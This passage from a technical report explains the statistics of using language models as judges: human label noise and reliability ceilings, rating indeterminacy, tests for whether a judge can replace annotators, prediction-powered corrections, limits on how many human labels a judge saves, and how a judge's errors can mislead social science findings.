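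The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.85 for Qwen3-8B. Each probe scored 0.06 to 0.11 higher than a predictor that combined the judge's stated confidence, its probabilities, its first choice and the lengths of the answers. The probes also worked on new texts without retraining, reaching 0.69 to 0.85 on 1,802 pairs from MT-Bench. They transferred better than the probe trained on LLMBar and tested on RewardBench 2, possibly because a judge's sensitivity to order is a more general property than human preference.

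Shaik and colleagues didn't test how much computation such a probe would save. Compared with judging every pair twice, the saving can't exceed half, because every pair still needs one verdict. Repeating the riskiest half of the pairs would save only a quarter. The benefit could be larger if the doubtful pairs went to a person or a much more expensive judge. Both studies predict errors in pairwise choices. For scores on a scale, an equivalent probe would predict how many points the judge is off.

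### Closed models

Outside researchers can't probe closed models such as Claude and Gemini, but they can still use the two-stage method with a closed judge. They can run the probe on an open model and send the judge only the texts with uncertain probe scores. To estimate when the judge itself is wrong, they have to rely on its stated confidence, the consistency of its answers across repeated prompts or, for pairs, their consistency across both orders.

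## How accurate can any grader be when people disagree?

Even a perfect grader would sometimes disagree with human labels, because the labels contain errors. The highest accuracy a grader can reach in a test therefore depends on how many people rated each text and why their ratings differ.

### Noisy labels lower every correlation

Suppose each text has a true score $T$, defined as the average rating from a very large pool of similar raters. One person's rating is $h = T + e$, where $e$ is noise, such as a slip or a hurried reading. The *reliability* of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the texts:

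$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(e)}.$$

If a grader's errors are unrelated to the raters' noise, its correlation with the ratings is

$$\text{corr}(j, h) = \sqrt{r}\;\text{corr}(j, T).$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage *attenuation*. A perfect grader has a correlation of 1 with $T$, so its correlation with the ratings is $\sqrt{r}$.

Averaging several people's ratings cancels some of the noise. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ raters:

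$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.5, the average of ten raters has a reliability of 5 / 5.5 = 0.91. The table shows the expected correlations for a perfect grader and for a judge whose correlation with the true scores is 0.80.

| Raters per text | Reliability | Perfect grader | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
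| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The judge is equally good in every row, but its observed correlation is much lower when only one person has rated each text. Dividing that correlation by $\sqrt{r}$ corrects for this. For example, the best judge of the psychology assignments at Manchester Metropolitan had a correlation of 0.43 with the official marks. If two markers' scores there correlated at only 0.47, the lowest figure in the older study of British degrees, a perfect grader would reach 0.69 and the judge's corrected correlation would be about 0.63.

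Noise in the human ratings also increases a grader's measured error. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4 points and a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect grader has a root mean squared error of about 1 point against one rater and 0.3 points against the average of ten. But noise explains little of the judges' error on toxicity in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, because the raters' agreement (an alpha of 0.68) implies a reliability of about 0.97 for the average of 15 people.

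### Agreement between two people is not a ceiling

A perfect grader would agree with a person more closely than two people agree with each other, because both people's ratings contain noise and the grader's don't. If the correlation between two people's ratings (their reliability) is $r$, a perfect grader's correlation with either person is $\sqrt{r}$. With a reliability of 0.5, that is 0.71. Researchers often treat the agreement between two people as the best result a judge could get, which sets the limit too low.

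Language models sometimes agree with human ratings more closely than people agree with each other. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) used restaurant reviews that crowd workers had rated from one to five stars. Two workers' ratings correlated at 0.67 on average, while GPT-4o's correlated with the human ratings at 0.80. A perfect grader would reach about 0.82 against one worker and 0.93 against the average of three. GPT-4o therefore did better than a typical worker, but it was not necessarily close to perfect.

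These formulas assume that raters make independent errors. If most of them miss the same sarcasm, the mistake becomes part of $T$, and adding more raters won't remove it. A judge that makes the same mistake will then look more accurate than it is.

### Noise or a real difference of opinion?

The formulas also treat all disagreement as noise. Suppose half the raters think a friendly insult between teammates counts as toxic and give it a 6, while the other half give it a 2. The average is 4, a score nobody chose. More raters would make that average more precise, but they wouldn't settle what "toxic" means. One way to separate noise from differing standards is to ask the same people again later, because answers that reflect a settled opinion will mostly stay the same.

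A single rater may also think more than one answer is correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy* and attributes it to missing context and vague definitions. Most rating tasks make people choose one answer, which hides the indeterminacy. Researchers can instead ask for a *response set*, which contains every answer the rater considers reasonable.

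Suppose 60 of 100 raters label a comment "toxic" and 40 label it "not toxic". Each rater may consider only one answer reasonable, or 30 of the 40 may also consider "toxic" reasonable, for a total of 90. The recorded choices are the same in both cases, but a moderator who removes a comment when at least 80% of people find the label "toxic" reasonable would keep this one in the first case and remove it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that such choices can't reveal which answers each rater finds reasonable unless the task specifies what to do when several seem right, for example by adding a "maybe" option.

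A judge and a person may agree that two answers are both reasonable but pick different ones, which matters when choosing a judge. Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, asking each model for both a single answer and a response set, meaning all the answers it considered reasonable. On the fluency of summaries, the chance that a judge that chose the negative answer would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53.

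When the researchers compared single answers on toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first as a judge and Mistral Small ranked second worst. Mistral ranked first when they compared response sets instead. Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral's were.

The 30% figure partly depends on an assumption about how often people would have accepted a second answer. The datasets contained only single human answers, so the researchers tried a range of values for this rate. The experiment shows that the usual ranking can be badly wrong, but measuring how often this happens would require real response sets.

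Collecting response sets for every text may also be unnecessary. In the simulations, 100 texts with both kinds of rating were enough to choose a judge almost as well as with complete response sets. The method covers yes-or-no questions and ordered scales with a fixed list of scores, but not continuous scores.

### Can a judge replace one of the annotators?

The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues measures a judge against human disagreement. It requires at least three annotators and roughly 50 to 100 texts. The researcher leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, for each text, whether the judge or the omitted annotator agrees more closely with the remaining annotators.

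Suppose three people rate a text 2, 3 and 5, and the judge gives it a 3. The researcher leaves out each person in turn and checks whether that person or the judge is closer to the other two ratings. The judge is much closer to 2 and 3 than the person who gave the 5 is, and closer to 3 and 5 than the person who gave the 2 is. It ties with the person who gave the 3, and a tie counts in favour of both.

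Over all the texts, this gives the share $\rho^{f}$ on which the judge does at least as well as the omitted person, and the share $\rho^{h}$ on which the person does at least as well as the judge. The judge wins against that person if a statistical test supports

$$\rho^{f} > \rho^{h} - \varepsilon.$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects that a judge is cheaper than a human annotator. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators after a correction for multiple tests.

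On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed with some type of prompt. With a plain prompt, none passed on summaries or on MT-Bench's chatbot conversations. On the summaries, adding four scored examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's average share of wins from 0 to 0.77 in repeated tests with three annotators and 100 texts.

Because of the allowance, a judge can pass the test while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. The test also compares the judge only with individuals, so a pass doesn't show that it can replace the average of ten raters. Careless annotators make the test easier to pass, although strong disagreement among annotators makes the results noisier and a pass less likely.

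A judge can also do well on the test by staying close to the common scores. On the summaries, Mistral-7B had a correlation of only 0.12 with human ratings, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. Yet with a plain prompt, Mistral-7B matched or beat the omitted annotator on 62% of the ratings, the highest share of any model, while GPT-4o did so on 48%. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the uneven distribution of scores and propose a version of the test that adjusts for it. Researchers should therefore report a correlation along with the test result.

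### Correcting an average with a small human sample

Many studies need only the average score of a large group of texts. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates such an average from many judge scores and a few human labels. The judge scores $N$ texts, and both the judge and people score a separate random sample of $n$ texts. In the form that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, use, the estimate is

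$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{judge only}} j_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both}} (h_i - j_i).$$

The first term is the judge's average. The second measures how far the judge's scores are from the human ones and corrects for the difference. The variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}(j)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(h - j)}{n}.$$

Suppose a judge gives 10,000 comments an average toxicity of 3.40. On another 200 comments, the judge's average is 3.35 and the human average is 2.95. The judge scores those 200 comments 0.40 points higher than the humans on average, so subtracting 0.40 from 3.40 gives a corrected estimate of 3.00. If the standard deviation is 1.5 for human scores (h) and 1.4 for the judge's scores (j), and their correlation is 0.8, then the variance of the difference is Var(h − j) = 2.25 + 1.96 − 3.36 = 0.85. The table compares three estimates.

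| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only, 10,000 texts | 3.40 | 3.37 to 3.43 |
| People only, 200 texts | 2.95 | 2.74 to 3.16 |
| Judge with human correction | 3.00 | 2.87 to 3.13 |

The judge's own interval is the narrowest, but it doesn't account for the judge's bias. The corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 500 human-labelled texts.

A poor judge can make the corrected estimate less precise than the human sample alone. In the example, this would happen with a correlation of 0.2. The usual solution is a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the human-only estimate, with the weight on the corrected one set to

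$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(h, j)}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(j)}.$$

This is 0.84 in the original example and 0.21 for the poor judge. With the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as the human-only one, but in practice researchers have to estimate the weight from the data.

The method corrects a group's average score but not the errors on individual texts. In the example, subtracting 0.40 from every score would still leave a typical error of 0.9 points per comment. The method also doesn't correct the average for each subgroup. A judge may be too harsh on one chatbot and too lenient on another, so a fair comparison requires human labels for both.

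The same formula works for a probe if its predictions replace $j_i$. The 200 texts must be a random sample, and none of them can come from the probe's training data. Texts picked because they looked difficult would give the wrong correction, unless the formula accounts for how they were chosen.

A fixed number of human ratings gives a more precise correction when spread over more texts. For example, one rating for each of 2,000 texts is better than ten for each of 200. The raters' noise averages out equally well in both designs, but the larger sample also averages out more of the judge's errors.

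For yes-or-no labels, a researcher can instead use the judge's error rates. If a judge catches 90% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, a flag rate of 26% implies that 20% of the comments are toxic. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these two rates into its estimate and lets them differ between groups of outputs.

### How many human labels a judge can save

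With unlimited judge scores and the best weight, human labels become more valuable by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. A correlation of 0.8 makes each label worth up to 2.8 labels. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is only 1.3. Collecting more judge scores can't get past this limit, and noisy labels lower it because they lower $\rho$.

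Dorner and colleagues prove a stricter limit for evaluating the newest models. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, it can't reduce the number of human labels by more than half. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The true score for each answer is yes or no, such as correct or incorrect.
- The human-labelled answers are a random sample.
- The estimate is unbiased, so it is right on average.
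- The judge's rate of agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the share of the model's answers that deserve a yes.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. One judge catches every wrong answer but also rejects 11% of the right ones. It agrees with the truth 90% of the time, and its squared correlation with the truth is 0.44, so each human label used with it is worth up to 1.8 human labels used alone. Another judge accepts 90% of answers at random. It agrees with the truth 82% of the time and has no bias on average, but it saves no human labels. High agreement alone therefore doesn't show that a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed.

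The limit also matters when researchers measure rare behaviour. If 2% of a model's answers are misaligned, a judge that calls every answer aligned already agrees with people on 98% of them. A judge has to exceed 98% agreement before it can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Dorner and colleagues calculated how much a judge could reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed on multiple-choice exam questions and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no judgments, the reduction was less than twofold except when the strongest judges evaluated a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the reduction slightly. The judges are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on the choice of models.

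Judges can reduce labeling further when grading is easier than answering. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the maximum reduction rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. The proof doesn't cover human ratings on a scale, so the factor of 2.8 for a correlation of 0.8 doesn't contradict it.

### Rankings without any human labels

When scores have two levels, a researcher can sometimes tell which of two models is better without human labels. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that a judge's scores give the correct ranking if the judge makes the same types of errors at the same rates for every model and is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. A better model then always gets a higher acceptance rate, even if the judge is too harsh. If judges treat only their own answers differently, two judges and four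 models are still enough to recover the ranking.

With three or more levels, these assumptions aren't always enough. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers from each of two models on a scale of 1 to 3. The table shows the judge's scores and the scores the answers would deserve if the judge's only mistake were giving a 1 to a third of the answers that deserve a 2.

| | Number of 1s | Number of 2s | Number of 3s | Average |
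|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, judge's scores | 30 | 40 | 30 | 2.00 |
| Model B, judge's scores | 38 | 20 | 42 | 2.04 |
| Model A, if the judge is harsh on 2s | 10 | 60 | 30 | 2.20 |
| Model B, if the judge is harsh on 2s | 28 | 30 | 42 | 2.14 |

Model B is better if the judge is always right, but model A is better if the judge scores middling answers too low. The judge treats both models the same way, and even a million scores wouldn't show which explanation is true.

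Despite this result, some rankings on a scale are still reliable. Vossler and colleagues point out that some models' scores differ so much that no plausible pattern of errors could reverse their order. For closer cases, they propose stating assumptions about the judge as probabilities and checking how much the ranking depends on them. A more direct solution is to use human labels to measure how often the judge confuses each pair of scores.

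Converting the scale to a yes or no may not avoid the problem. If one model's answers fall closer to the cut-off, the judge will probably misclassify more of them, so its error rates will differ between the two models.

### When a judge's errors change a study's conclusions

Error rates that differ between groups can also create false findings. Suppose a researcher compares 2,000 tweets that mention a politician with 2,000 that don't, and 20% of each group actually complain about content moderation. The judge catches 90% of the complaints in both groups, but wrongly flags 15% of the other tweets in the first group and 10% in the second. The measured complaint rates would then be 30% and 26%. This difference would be statistically significant in a standard test (p ≈ 0.005), although the true rates are equal and the judge labels 88% of the tweets correctly.

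In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often researchers would reach a wrong conclusion because of their choice of model, prompt or settings. They call this "LLM hacking", whether it is accidental or deliberate. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusions from running the same regression on human labels and on a model's labels.

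The overall error rate is the average of two rates: how often a model's labels produced a significant effect when the human labels showed none, and how often they missed a significant effect or reversed its direction. It was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, compared with about 63% for random conclusions. Missed effects were more common than false ones. Even when the labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the effect was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model.

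Error rates were highest for results close to the threshold of p = 0.05, where they approached 70%. This is partly because even a change from p = 0.049 to 0.051 counts as a wrong conclusion. The human result is also only an estimate from a limited sample. Error rates also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology and the framing of issues. The choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation.

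Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. However, they had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so agreement was perfect or nearly perfect on many tasks. With so little variation in agreement, the result doesn't show that human disagreement is harmless.

A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by trying different models and prompts. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, and a significant effect in the wrong direction for 68.3% of those with a real effect. These figures come from at least 90 combinations per task, including some very small models, so they reflect what is possible with a lot of searching. Baumann and colleagues recommend fixing the model and prompt before looking at the results, which would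 prevent this kind of search.

Human labels protected best against false effects. With 100 human labels alone, the rate of false effects was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers combined human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections related to prediction-powered inference brought the rate down to the intended level, but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

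Some of that increase results from estimating uncertainty accurately. Without a correction, the analysis treats thousands of judge labels as if they were all correct, so its intervals are too narrow and it finds more effects, both real and false. A correction widens the intervals, so small effects become hard to detect unless the human sample is large. Even with 1,000 human labels and no judge labels, the overall error rate was about 20%. The study tested only yes-or-no labels, so the rates may differ for scores on a scale.
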